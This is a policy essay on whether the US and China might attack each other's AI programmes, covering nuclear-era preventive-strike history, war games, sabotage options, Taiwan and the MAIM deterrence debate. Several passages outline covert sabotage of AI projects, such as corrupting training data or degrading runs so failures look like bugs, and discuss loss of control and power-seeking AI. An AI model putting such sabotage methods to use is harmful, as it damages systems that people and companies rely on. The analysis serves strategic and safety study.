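After the Second World War, some American and British figures wanted to attack the Soviet Union, or threaten to, before it could build nuclear weapons. They feared that a hostile dictatorship would soon be able to destroy Western cities. In 1948 Winston Churchill, then leader of the opposition, told the American ambassador that the West should threaten to raze Soviet cities unless Moscow withdrew from eastern Germany. In 1950, a year after the first Soviet test, the US Navy Secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel peace. The Truman administration disowned the speech.

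No attack took place. The United States had only a few dozen atomic bombs in 1948, and a military study the next year found that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not by itself force a surrender. The Soviet army might meanwhile have overrun western Europe. Many Americans also thought it wrong to start such a war. And American intelligence had judged 1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949.

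The American monopoly on nuclear weapons is the best historical test of the finding that states are more likely to attack to keep a monopoly than to prevent one. The United States expected the Soviet Union, its main enemy, to build the most powerful weapon ever made, and did not attack to stop it.

#### China, 1963–1964

President Kennedy feared that a nuclear-armed China would dominate Asia and behave more recklessly than the Soviet Union. In July 1963 he told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev was not interested. American officials also studied air strikes, sabotage and raids by forces from Taiwan.

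A State Department study concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify an attack. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided to let China test a bomb rather than attack without provocation. The bomb China tested the following month used enriched uranium, which surprised American analysts, who had expected plutonium. An attack based on what they knew could have missed an important part of the programme.

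Although China had no nuclear weapons at the time and the United States had thousands, the Johnson administration thought an attack on China's nuclear programme would gain too little and carry too great a risk of a wider war. Fears of a nuclear-armed China also proved exaggerated. President Nixon visited Beijing less than eight years after China's first nuclear test.

#### Iraq, 1981

Israel feared that Iraq would use Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, to make plutonium for a bomb. On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor before it began operating. The raid took minutes, and Iraq could do little in response.

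The longer-term effect of the Osirak raid is disputed. Iraq never rebuilt the reactor, and it had no bomb when the Gulf War began ten years later. But international inspectors and French technicians would have made it hard to divert plutonium from Osirak secretly. After the raid, Saddam Hussein expanded the effort to get a bomb and moved it to hidden uranium-enrichment plants. Coalition bombing in 1991 missed much of that programme, which inspectors found and dismantled after the war. The raid may therefore have led Iraq to replace a slow programme that outsiders could watch with a more intensive, secret one.

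#### Iran, 2025 and 2026

By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. Israel feared that Iran could build a bomb too quickly for anyone to stop it. On 13 June Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear sites, scientists and air defences. Nine days later, American bombers hit the underground enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz, and American missiles hit a site at Isfahan.

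The attacks badly damaged Iran's ability to enrich uranium. American estimates of how long they delayed the programme ranged from a few months to about two years. International inspectors lost access to the sites and could no longer verify where the enriched uranium was, so the attackers knew less than before about what remained.

In 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, in a wider war that was about more than its nuclear programme. That they attacked again within a year shows that the first campaign had not resolved the dispute. Iran retaliated against American interests across the Gulf.

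Bombing seems to work best against a programme that depends on one building. Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria in 2007, and Syria never replaced it. Iraq and Iran had more people, money and sites to fall back on, and American and Chinese AI companies have far more than either.

### When the target already has nuclear weapons

All the attacks Fuhrmann counts were on countries without nuclear weapons. The closest case of one great power planning to attack another's nuclear programme after the other had produced a bomb came in 1969, when the Soviet Union considered attacking China, as notes Prebeck, who studied preventive attack for the US Air Force. The two countries had fought on their border in March, and in August a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear facilities.

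The Soviet Union did not attack China, even though it could have destroyed most of the country and China had only a small arsenal with few ways to deliver it. Chinese nuclear weapons were one of several reasons for Soviet caution. Moscow also faced American disapproval and the prospect of a long war against a very large population. But if a few crude weapons helped deter a superpower, today's Chinese and American arsenals should deter much more strongly.

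A nuclear arsenal doesn't deter every attack on its owner. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian strategic bombers at bases deep inside Russia, and Russia did not use nuclear weapons in response. But Ukraine and Russia had already been at war for more than three years, whereas a strike by China or the United States on the other's data centres would break a peace.

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something "ostensibly harmless". A data centre looks like an ordinary business, and the same machines may serve hospitals and banks. The public would immediately see a missile crisis as a threat, but would have to be persuaded that a training run was one.

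AI also lacks a clear threshold. A nuclear test is a definite event that other countries can detect, and even before a test, uranium enriched to a given level is a known number of steps from a bomb. Nobody agrees on how to recognise AGI or how far a given system is from it. A government that wanted to strike just in time would not know when to act. It might put off the decision until the rival's AI was already in use or, if it were more fearful, attack years too soon.

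A declining state's decision to attack may depend as much on how quickly its leaders expect to win as on how far they expect to fall. Lee's *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?* examines twelve power shifts among great powers between 1860 and 1945. The declining state was likely to fight if it planned for a quick war of manoeuvre, but the shift usually passed peacefully if the state expected to win only by wearing the enemy down. Lee finds that this distinction correctly predicts the outcome in the large majority of cases, better than three rival theories.

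Twelve cases from before the nuclear age are weak evidence of how leaders with nuclear weapons would behave. Still, the pattern suggests that AI would be most dangerous if it gave leaders a plan of attack that seemed quick. The obvious candidate is a cyberattack meant to disable a rival's data centres overnight.

### What happens when officials play it through

Because nobody has faced this decision, researchers have used games to see how people in government might approach it. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a RAND exercise called "Two Moonshots". Players acted as senior US officials, with a facilitator as the National Security Advisor. The players had to choose among courses of action presented by their staffs and recommend one to the president.

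The exercise had two turns. Players learned from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company asked for government support, saying it had crossed a performance threshold that amounted to AGI.

Players spent much of their time trying to judge whether China's timetable was realistic and whether the American company really had what it claimed, and they found both difficult. They wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether AGI would give the first country to build it a lasting advantage.

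Their answers to that question shaped what they were willing to do. Players who thought AGI would give a lasting advantage more seriously considered options that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. They also called for a more aggressive response, so fast that it would have to bypass normal government procedures. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to slow China's progress or speed up America's. Those who put safety first were prepared to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing.

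This fits the RAND study closely, since belief in a lasting first-mover advantage made players more aggressive in the game and raises the danger in the theory. The evidence is limited because players were advising an imaginary president and China's moves were scripted, so the players did not face an opponent who might retaliate. But the game does suggest how the decision could go wrong, since officials in the game who accepted an alarming technical claim also thought they had less time to check it.

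Clark argues that if leaders are most likely to attack when they believe in powerful AI, experts who advise them on how powerful it may become could make war more likely. He does not conclude that experts should keep quiet. The game is one reason to agree with him, because players' ignorance left them dependent on unverified claims.

### The practical options

*Superpowers and AGI*, a 2026 report by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, asks the US government to prepare for the possibility that China gets to AGI first. Stokes, a former Obama administration official, accepts that the United States is now months ahead, but thinks China could make a surprise breakthrough. He wants the government to study whether diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks or military force could stop it. The military options include strikes on the data centres that train and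 run a Chinese AGI, possibly before China finishes developing it.

Stokes is calling for planning rather than an attack. He wants the Defense Department and the National Security Agency to work out what evidence would justify such extreme steps, which sites they would need to hit and with what weapons. He warns that such strikes could set off a full-scale war with China. William Hartung, who studies the arms trade and military policy at the non-profit Project on Government Oversight, called the idea of bombing Chinese data centres over their possible future use "the height of recklessness".

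There is good reason to study the evidence in advance, since the players in the RAND exercise badly needed it. But planning a strike is itself risky. If Beijing learned of detailed American plans to bomb its data centres, it could take them as proof that conflict was coming, one of the beliefs that make a preventive attack more likely.

Stealing China's technology would be less dangerous than sabotaging it. Stokes argues that Washington could justify theft legally and morally because China has allegedly stolen American technology, although for decades US intelligence agencies have not been organised to steal technical secrets. Theft also addresses the fear of being behind more directly than sabotage does, because a state that has copied its rival's AI is no longer behind. The rival would have no loss to retaliate for, since it would still have its own technology.

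#### Cyberattack

Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, is the best-known example of cyber sabotage. In 2009 and 2010 it destroyed about a thousand centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant by making them spin at damaging speeds. Iran replaced them within months and went on to enrich far more uranium than before.

An attack on an AI project could corrupt its training data, introduce subtle errors into its code or damage its cooling and power systems. If the company blamed a bug, the attacker might gain months without facing retaliation. Companies may also keep quiet about an intrusion they do notice. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out that OpenAI did not tell the authorities about a serious breach in 2023, because it judged that the attacker had no connection to a foreign government.

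Secrecy would help an attacker avoid war, but it could also leave the attacker unsure whether the sabotage had worked or whether the company had kept clean backups. Rendall and colleagues consider it unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's programme at all. A failed attack could also lead the rival to improve its security and become more secretive.

#### Strikes on data centres

Large AI data centres are hard to hide. According to the Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*, training a model can take more than 100,000 specialised chips, and a single training run may soon need a gigawatt of power, enough for a city. Satellites can see buildings, substations and cooling equipment this large, and most of these are far more fragile than an underground enrichment plant.

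Destroying the AI itself is much harder. A trained model is a file that its owner can copy to other sites, and the researchers would still know how they made it. An attack would destroy chips and power supplies, so the delay would depend on how fast the rival could replace them or move the work elsewhere. It would hurt China more than the United States, because China has fewer chips and finds them harder to replace. American companies have more sites to fall back on, though fewer of those could handle the largest training runs.

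In March 2026, during its war with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The Washington Times (2026) reported that analysts believed both sides had attacked data centres. Early in the war, a strike hit a data centre that handled banking transactions. The newspaper's sources said these included most payments to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The Guards reportedly threatened to hit the Stargate AI data centre in the Emirates if American forces bombed Iran's electricity grid.

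These attacks took place in a war that had already started, and nobody made them to stop AGI. But they show that governments now treat data centres as military targets, and that American companies have put some of theirs within range of hostile states. China could damage American computing capacity by attacking data centres in the Gulf. That would be a smaller step than attacking American soil, although China would be attacking countries with which it has good relations.

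#### Blocking the supply of chips

The United States already uses the mildest of these options, export controls. Since 2022 it has restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them, though it now allows some sales of Nvidia's H200. Export controls slow a rival without killing anyone, and governments can tighten or loosen them in stages, which makes them useful in bargaining.

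Export controls work slowly and have loopholes. Chinese companies have bought smuggled chips and rented computing power abroad. The controls also give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry. China can also retaliate. IAPS warns that AI data centres depend on some Chinese-made components, which Beijing could withhold or tamper with.

A severe chip embargo, meant as an alternative to war, could provoke one. In 1941 the United States cut off most of Japan's oil. Japan's leaders calculated that their navy would run short within about two years, and they attacked while they still had fuel. Chips are less vital than oil was to Japan, because a country that can't get new chips can still use the ones it has. But if Chinese leaders saw AGI as essential to their survival and thought the embargo would permanently deny it to them, they would face a similar choice.

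### Taiwan

A crisis over Taiwan is a more likely way for AI to contribute to war than a sudden strike on an American or Chinese data centre. China claimed the island long before AI chips became important, and the United States has armed it for decades. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the belief that whoever reaches AGI first wins has raised the risk of a US–Chinese conflict, possibly over Taiwan. AI could contribute to war in such a crisis by making leaders a little less willing to back down, even if they never decided to start a war over AI itself.

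Taiwan's chip plants supply Chinese industry, so an invasion that wrecked them would hurt China's own economy. Taiwanese writers have called this dependence a "silicon shield". American export controls weaken the shield, because China has less to lose from the destruction of chips it is not allowed to buy. If Chinese leaders thought those chips were about to give the United States a permanent advantage, they might even see some benefit in the plants being destroyed.

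Capturing the chip plants would be much less useful. They need machines, spare parts, chemicals and software from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States, as well as thousands of engineers who might flee or refuse to work. China would probably be unable to make advanced chips in them for years.

The fighting might not stay conventional. In *From Catastrophic Stability to Optimal Instability*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Keay and Peters (2026) report a finding from an exercise called Azure Dragon that a high-intensity conventional war over Taiwan could lead to limited nuclear war. They use this to argue for a stronger American nuclear posture in the region, which others would dispute. The finding is easier to accept, because each side would have strong reasons to attack bases, ships and command systems that the other might also need for its nuclear forces.

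Losing Taiwan's chip plants would slow AI development sharply but not stop it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on what a US government project to build superintelligence would require, notes that companies make and package AI chips largely in Taiwan. Packaging joins the processor to the fast memory it needs, so a plant in Arizona that makes only the processors does not end the dependence on Taiwan. Moving these supply chains to the United States would take years.

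Existing chips would keep working, so nobody would lose the AI they already had, but computing power would grow more slowly. Suppose the world has 100 units of AI computing power and expects to add another 100 in the next year. If a war removes nine-tenths of the new supply, the total reaches 110 instead of 200. Companies could still improve their algorithms, perhaps with AI doing much of the research, but with so few new chips they would have to choose between training new models and serving customers.

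The loss of chip production would fall mainly on the United States and its partners, because they buy most of the chips. Huawei has an estimated 4% of Nvidia's capacity in 2026, according to Anthropic's policy paper. If Nvidia lost 90% of its output and Huawei lost nothing, that figure would rise to 40%. Even then, China would make fewer chips than the United States, which would also keep its much larger prewar stock. Huawei would probably lose output too, since it depends on foreign equipment and a war would probably bring a blockade.

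## Mutual assured AI malfunction, or deterrence by threat of sabotage

The threat of sabotage could change what states do even if nobody ever attacks a rival's AI programme. If every government expected its rivals to wreck any project that came close to superintelligence, none might start one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) proposed this idea as mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime in which rivals answer any state's aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI with preventive sabotage. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, now leads AI at Meta.

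The proposal drew a lot of criticism, much of it from people who share its premise that a race to superintelligence would be dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja replied to the main critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025).

### How the proposal works

Suppose one state gets close to superintelligence before the others. If it keeps control of its AI, it could design and field new weapons much faster than its rivals, and perhaps disarm them. If it loses control, the AI could threaten everyone, including the state's own allies. A rival's survival is in danger either way, so the rival has a reason to stop the project without working out which outcome is more likely. Promises would not remove that reason. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that Russia would take little comfort if the United States promised to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

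This mistrust is another instance of the commitment problem. The danger of losing control of AI adds to the mistrust, because even a state that fully trusted its rival's intentions could fear its rival's mistakes.

The trigger for action is fully automated AI research, which Hendrycks and his co-authors call an intelligence recursion. Hendrycks's example is thousands of AIs designing the next generation of AI by themselves, rather than assisting human researchers as they do today. Automated research could lengthen a short lead just when humans were supervising least, so the same activity would create both the danger of domination and the danger of losing control.

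States would respond in steps, which strategists call an escalation ladder. They would start by spying on the project. They could then sabotage it covertly, for instance by degrading training runs so that the failures looked like ordinary bugs. If that did not work, they could launch open cyberattacks, then physically attack data centres and their power supplies, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the other side a chance to back down and lets the attacker see whether a harsher measure is needed.

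Several measures are meant to keep sabotage from escalating. Governments would tell each other what kinds of project they could not tolerate and how they would respond. They would build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill few people, and would not bury or fortify them. They would also develop ways to check where AI chips are and what a data centre is doing, so that nobody attacks one that only runs a chatbot. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a minimal version needs no new treaty, but that the more stable versions include verification and enforcement.

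### A prediction and a recommendation

*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that states will deter each other by threatening sabotage by default, and also recommends that they organise this deterrence. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, complained that the paper blurred the two claims. They assessed only the prediction. A defender of the proposal, commenting under their article, agreed that the paper could have been clearer. On this reading, the prediction starts from the fact that AI projects currently happen to need huge concentrations of computing power, which other states can watch and cripple. The recommendation is to preserve that vulnerability even if the technology changes, for example by keeping computers in a few large centres when developers no longer need to.

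Even if the prediction is right, the result could be terrible if sabotage grew into a war. In the IAPS paper on deterrence, Oscar Delaney argues that whether MAIM is desirable depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to solve alignment with and without extra time, and how a future shared with China compares with one the United States dominates. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly hopeless without a long pause might accept some risk of missile strikes to get one, while someone who mainly fears a nuclear winter would not.

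These views lead to opposite policies. According to Delaney, an American government that wanted MAIM would put data centres in remote places and make China more aware of the risks of racing. It would also stop short of the highest level of computer security, so that rivals could see into its projects and disable them without missiles. A government that wanted to race would fortify its data centres, spread AI training across many sites and promise severe retaliation for any attack.

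Computer security is the most awkward of these choices. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), note that AI labs would need defences strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let other governments in. Hendrycks and his co-authors need such defences because their plan relies on sabotage by governments but also aims to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. It is not obvious that anyone can maintain that balance for long. A weakness that lets in Chinese intelligence may also let in a skilled criminal gang, and AI is making such gangs more capable.

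### Retaliation and disruption

MAIM takes its name from mutual assured destruction (MAD), the condition in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. But under MAIM, a state threatens to disrupt an AI project before anyone has attacked, rather than to retaliate after an attack as under MAD.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of the race to AGI, shows why retaliation is so powerful. Suppose a nuclear first strike costs I to attempt and disarms the enemy with probability π. If it succeeds, the attacker gains V. If it fails, the attacker suffers retaliation costing D. A strike is worthwhile only if

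V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π

With I = 10 and D = 1,000, a strike that is 90% likely to succeed is worthwhile for any prize above about 122. If the chance of success is only 10%, the prize has to exceed 9,100. Submarines and mobile launchers keep the chance of success, π, very low, so hardly any prize is large enough.

In the model's AGI race, nobody can threaten this kind of retaliation. If the leader reaches AGI and keeps control of it, the follower is too weak to hit back, and if the leader loses control, the follower suffers as well. This argument assumes that AGI brings complete dominance, which Fearon and others have good reasons to doubt. If the assumption holds, a threat has to work before the project is finished, and MAIM is an attempt to provide such a threat.

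Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, thinks the comparison with MAD is misleading. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he says that peace in the Cold War depended on neither side being able to get away with a first strike, whereas MAIM makes first strikes a permanent policy. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made MAD work, including an unmistakable trigger, a visible attack, a known attacker and weapons that reliably survive and reach their targets. They find each feature missing or doubtful in MAIM.

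Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these are the wrong standards. The ability to sabotage does not need to survive a first strike, because the sabotage would come first. The prospect of sabotage can also deter a state that doesn't know who would carry it out. And MAIM only has to hold for some years, until states can reach an agreement they can verify, while MAD has had to hold for generations.

Sabotage can deter even if nobody can trace it, but a victim that cannot tell who attacked it may punish the wrong state. Delaney suggests that Russia has more reason than China to sabotage American AI, since it cannot otherwise compete. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an article making the case for MAIM, likewise names Vladimir Putin as a leader with little chance of getting the technology first. If Russia crippled an American training run, the United States might well blame China.

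Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. That example gives their argument little support, because the threat of force did not deter Iran, which kept enriching uranium until it was attacked.

### What a rival could see

A state can only sabotage a dangerous project in time if it knows the project exists. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), gives four reasons why a state might not know. The easiest things to count, such as chips and data centres, may be poor indicators of how close a country is to superintelligence. Progress may come in bursts too quick for spies to follow. The work is spread over many laboratories and sites. And spying to monitor a rival looks much like spying to steal its technology, so watching more closely can make relations worse.

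Arnold's main example is DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025. DeepSeek built it with much less money and infrastructure than leading American models needed, partly because of better algorithms. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them, and an analyst counting chips would have missed it.

A government could overestimate or underestimate how close its rival is to superintelligence. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service, conclude that China was about to build superintelligence, and sabotage a harmless project. Or it might miss a new way of designing AI models and fail to act. A government that thinks failing to act would be fatal will tend to risk an unnecessary attack. If its rival knows this, the rival has a reason to strike first.

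Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. Their proposal at least includes inspections. This is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM creates the problem, but it doesn't show that MAIM can work despite poor visibility, because a state needs better information to target sabotage well than to become afraid of a rival.

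Getting a rival to accept inspections is also difficult. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that a state could do this by threatening sabotage. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), points out that this is circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to disable a dangerous project if it needs the inspections to find out which project is dangerous. It could instead threaten targets it can already see, such as ordinary data centres or sites unrelated to AI, but that would be a much more aggressive policy.

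Barnett and Scher express the requirement in terms of breakout time, which is how long a country would need to move secretly from permitted AI to dangerous AI. Its rivals have to notice and respond within that time. If they need two months to notice, one to decide and one to act, they can stop a breakout that takes six months but not one that takes three.

States could improve their chances by letting each other observe their AI development, as the Treaty on Open Skies allowed its members to fly reconnaissance over one another's territory. They could also lengthen breakout times by dismantling data centres, as the naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington treaty of 1922. Lengthening breakout times gets harder once AI systems can automate AI research, because even a country with few chips might then break out quickly. Barnett and Scher suggest that states might have to delete their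 best systems, but nobody knows how to prove that no copies remain.

The United States and China may also not see each other's AI work equally well. Arnold thinks China probably has the easier task, because American laboratories are poorly protected and an open society is easier to spy on. Chinese companies release many of their models openly, which helps the Americans. But a saboteur would need to know about the work that produces a model, and the model can appear months after that work.

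### Where to draw the line

Abecassis's more serious criticism is that, of the seven conditions he sets out for deterrence, MAIM is weakest on those about the red line. The target must be unable to do what is forbidden without crossing the line, and the deterring state must be able to monitor the line and explain it. The deterring state must also be able and willing to carry out its threat, and the threat must harm the target more than crossing the line would benefit it. Finally, the target's leaders must respond to incentives.

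If fully automated AI research is the red line, a rival that waits until someone crosses it will have little time left to act. Abecassis notes that some people think the step from there to a decisive advantage could be too quick for anyone to respond. Developers may also cross the line gradually, with no single advance large enough to justify an attack, a tactic strategists call salami slicing. They can get closer to the line without aiming at automated research, because a model trained to be better at ordinary programming will probably be better at AI research too. Its makers can also improve it considerably after the main training is over.

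The share of short research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete unaided doubled between March and October 2026, to just under half. At that level, AI is still assisting human researchers, while completing 100% of much longer tasks unaided would clearly be a recursion. Nobody has said at what point between the two a state should respond with a cyberattack.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give a recursion months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also deny that deterrence needs precise lines. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, yet no country has taken down the US power grid. They think a threshold as vague as "AGI" would be useless, but that governments could start with a rough line and refine it through talks.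 If talks failed, a government could use a first act of covert sabotage to signal that the other side had gone too far.

Vague threats do work in some cases. Both sides would recognise a nationwide blackout, for example, even if they were unsure about smaller attacks. But a laboratory could move from half-automated to mostly automated research without any such recognisable event, and its own managers might disagree about when the change happened. Covert sabotage is also a poor way to explain a red line, because it is designed to look like a bug and the victim may take it for one.

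Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering enough of them in one place to train a leading model. Factories and data centres are easier to see than research methods. But states would also give up some useful AI along with the dangerous kind, and the result would be closer to a moratorium than to MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that if automated research proved too late a line, inspections could support earlier ones with wider safety margins, so the two sides are closer on this point than the titles of their papers suggest.

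### Whether the balance would be stable

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, made the best-known criticism of MAIM in a 2025 essay. They argued that because nobody could tell when a rival's project had become dangerous, each side would watch the other with something close to paranoia. They warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", a warning Mazarr has since restated. They also pointed out that the threat of sabotage might encourage a state to race to superintelligence instead of stopping, because a state that got there before anyone attacked could use it to block the attack.

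*The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth's September 2026 column for Bloomberg Opinion, compares the AI race to Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. It draws on Thomas Schelling, a leading theorist of nuclear strategy, who imagined two enemies with matches in a room full of petrol. Neither can believably threaten to burn them both to death, but each can make an accident more likely. Escalating sabotage would put pressure on a rival in the same way, since each step would somewhat raise the risk of a war that neither side intended.

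Hendrycks and Khoja think these critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. If one country approaches superintelligence with no agreement to restrain it, others will consider force whether or not anyone has written a doctrine. A country such as Russia might go straight to preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' AI. In their view, agreed steps short of war are better than none. They also reject the RAND group's description of the sabotage threat as "unilateral and coercive", because they regard a bid for total dominance as the coercive act and sabotage as self-defence.

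The strength of this argument depends on what would happen without MAIM. If leaders already expect a rival's AI to ruin them, an escalation ladder gives them options to try before missile strikes. Mazarr doubts that they expect this. He thinks superintelligence will arrive in many uneven steps over a long period, and that the leading countries will be able to see this. In that case, a public doctrine of sabotage could spread the fear it is supposed to manage and make conflict look inevitable.

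Barnett and Scher rate the danger of war as high both in a world of mutual sabotage and in one where the US government races for superintelligence. They rate the danger of losing control as medium in the first case and high in the second, so MAIM rates better than an all-out race. Compared with continued private development with little government involvement, MAIM has a higher danger of war (high rather than medium) but a lower danger of losing control. Barnett and Scher don't expect such private development to last, and all of these ratings are only informed judgments.

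Hendrycks and Khoja's defence also has a gap concerning leaders' beliefs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that MAIM works only if leaders already believe in it. A government that doesn't think its project looks threatening will not expect sabotage, so it will not hold back and may see the first attack as unprovoked aggression. In a nuclear crisis there is always a danger that somebody has not understood the threat, and the threat of sabotage would be much newer and less familiar.

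### Whether sabotage would work

Wildeford and Delaney question whether sabotage would be necessary, since China may stay only months behind the United States, by stealing American models if necessary. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn those months into an enormous gap in ability. The defender who commented under Wildeford and Delaney's article added that small, stable leads would reduce the incentive to attack, and that theft could count as a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap. On that view, small leads would remove the need for MAIM but would not disprove its reasoning.

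A bigger problem is that sabotage may fail, since companies can rebuild or move their training. The victim may also retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear retaliation. Mazarr says neither the United States nor China could destroy the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

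Abecassis also offers evidence from the war games Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, in which American and Chinese players often covertly sabotaged each other's AI projects. The sabotage slowed both sides, but Abecassis had not yet seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted development. The sample is small, and a game's rules partly determine what sabotage can do. But the results are consistent with what happened with Stuxnet, which Abecassis says probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached.

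Hendrycks and Khoja think the means of sabotage are adequate for now. Leading AI projects need hardware worth billions of dollars, in buildings too large and too hot to put underground easily. Their security is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of their best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a state racing to develop AI could not spend on AI.

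Better defences could make sabotage harder. AI can help to find and fix weaknesses in software, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a well-funded project might set so many AIs to this work that even a major state could not break in. Better surveillance would also make covert agents easier to catch. If cyberattack and covert sabotage both stopped working, only missiles would be left. A government might then have to choose between accepting a rival's superintelligence and bombing a nuclear power, perhaps on a mistaken guess about which data centre held the dangerous system. Barnett and Scher note that repeated sabotage could itself lead to this situation, because the defender learns from each attack which weakness to fix.

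Supporters answer that states should avoid hardening their AI projects against sabotage, and that a state which does so anyway, while refusing inspections and talks, has revealed its intentions. This seems too simple, because AI companies also have ordinary reasons to improve their security, such as protecting themselves from criminals, competitors and their own badly behaved AI systems. A company that fixed its software for those reasons would look much the same from outside as one preparing a bid for dominance. If rivals treated good security as proof of hostile intentions, they could escalate without good reason.

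Even successful sabotage would only delay AI development. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that algorithms and chips would keep improving until developers no longer needed giant data centres to go beyond the current frontier. The delay could still be valuable if researchers used it to solve alignment. But a state under this kind of pressure would also want AI that could defeat a powerful enemy, and training AI for that purpose might make the AI more inclined to seek power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that the net effect on the danger from misaligned AI is unclear.

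### When the threat would deter

Rehman and his colleagues also questioned whether the threat of sabotage would make a state halt its AI project. The state would lose the project whether it halted or was sabotaged, and if the two losses are about equal, it has little reason to halt.

Suppose a finished project is worth 100 to the state that builds it, a disabled one leaves the state 10 worse off, and abstaining is worth 0. If rivals disable the project with probability p, starting it is worth

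100(1 − p) − 10p = 100 − 110p

This stays above 0 until p reaches 100/110, or about 91%. The state is therefore deterred only if it thinks the chance of disablement is higher than that, and few forms of sabotage are that reliable.

The answer changes if abstaining has value of its own. When rivals also abstain, the state is safe from their superintelligence, and nobody risks losing control. If this is worth 40, the state abstains when 100 − 110p is below 40, or when p is above 60/110, about 55%. That is still hard to achieve, but a rival with good hackers and some missiles might manage it.

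| Situation | Value of not starting | Value if disabled | Chance of disablement needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstaining brings nothing | 0 | −10 | above 91% |
| Rivals abstain too | 40 | −10 | above 55% |
| Rivals abstain, and also attack other targets if provoked | 40 | −100 | above 30% |
| Rivals abstain, but sabotage only delays the project | 40 | 50 | no chance is high enough |
| A rival carries on in secret | −50 | −10 | no chance is high enough |

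A secret rival project is the worst case for MAIM. A state that expects one is better off building its own and having it destroyed than stopping, because stopping would leave it defenseless against the rival. Deterrence therefore requires good verification as well as good sabotage, so that each side believes the other has stopped too.

If sabotage can only delay a project, the deterring state has to threaten something worse. Abecassis describes this as a move from deterrence by denial, which makes the forbidden act likely to fail, to deterrence by punishment, which makes a state regret the act even if it succeeds. In the example, punishment can deter with a lower chance of disabling the project, but it means attacking targets outside the AI industry and raises the danger of war. Abecassis also notes that leaders who dislike gambling would be easier to deter than these averages suggest. Leaders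 who thought their country's survival was at stake, however, might be harder to deter.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply to Rehman and his colleagues that MAIM can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. The state would have to spend money on defences that it could have spent on research, and its rivals would learn how determined it was. They also want to direct the threat at the most dangerous methods, above all a recursion, so that a state has a reason to choose safer ones. The arithmetic supports this. If slower development that keeps humans in charge is worth 70 and provokes nobody, the state prefers it to a recursion once the chance of disablement exceeds 30/110, or about 27%. Pushing a state from one method to another is much easier than making it give up AI.

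### The premises that matter most

Delaney, writing alone for IAPS, reduces the prediction to three premises, with the United States in the lead and China as the possible saboteur:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence (70% likely).
2. China then takes action that delays American AI by at least six months (60%, if the first premise holds).
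3. The United States backs down instead of risking a world war (60%, if the first two hold).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25%. Certainty about the first premise would raise the result to 36%, and certainty about either of the others to 42%. Modest doubts about all three, rather than strong doubt about any one, make it unlikely that they all hold.

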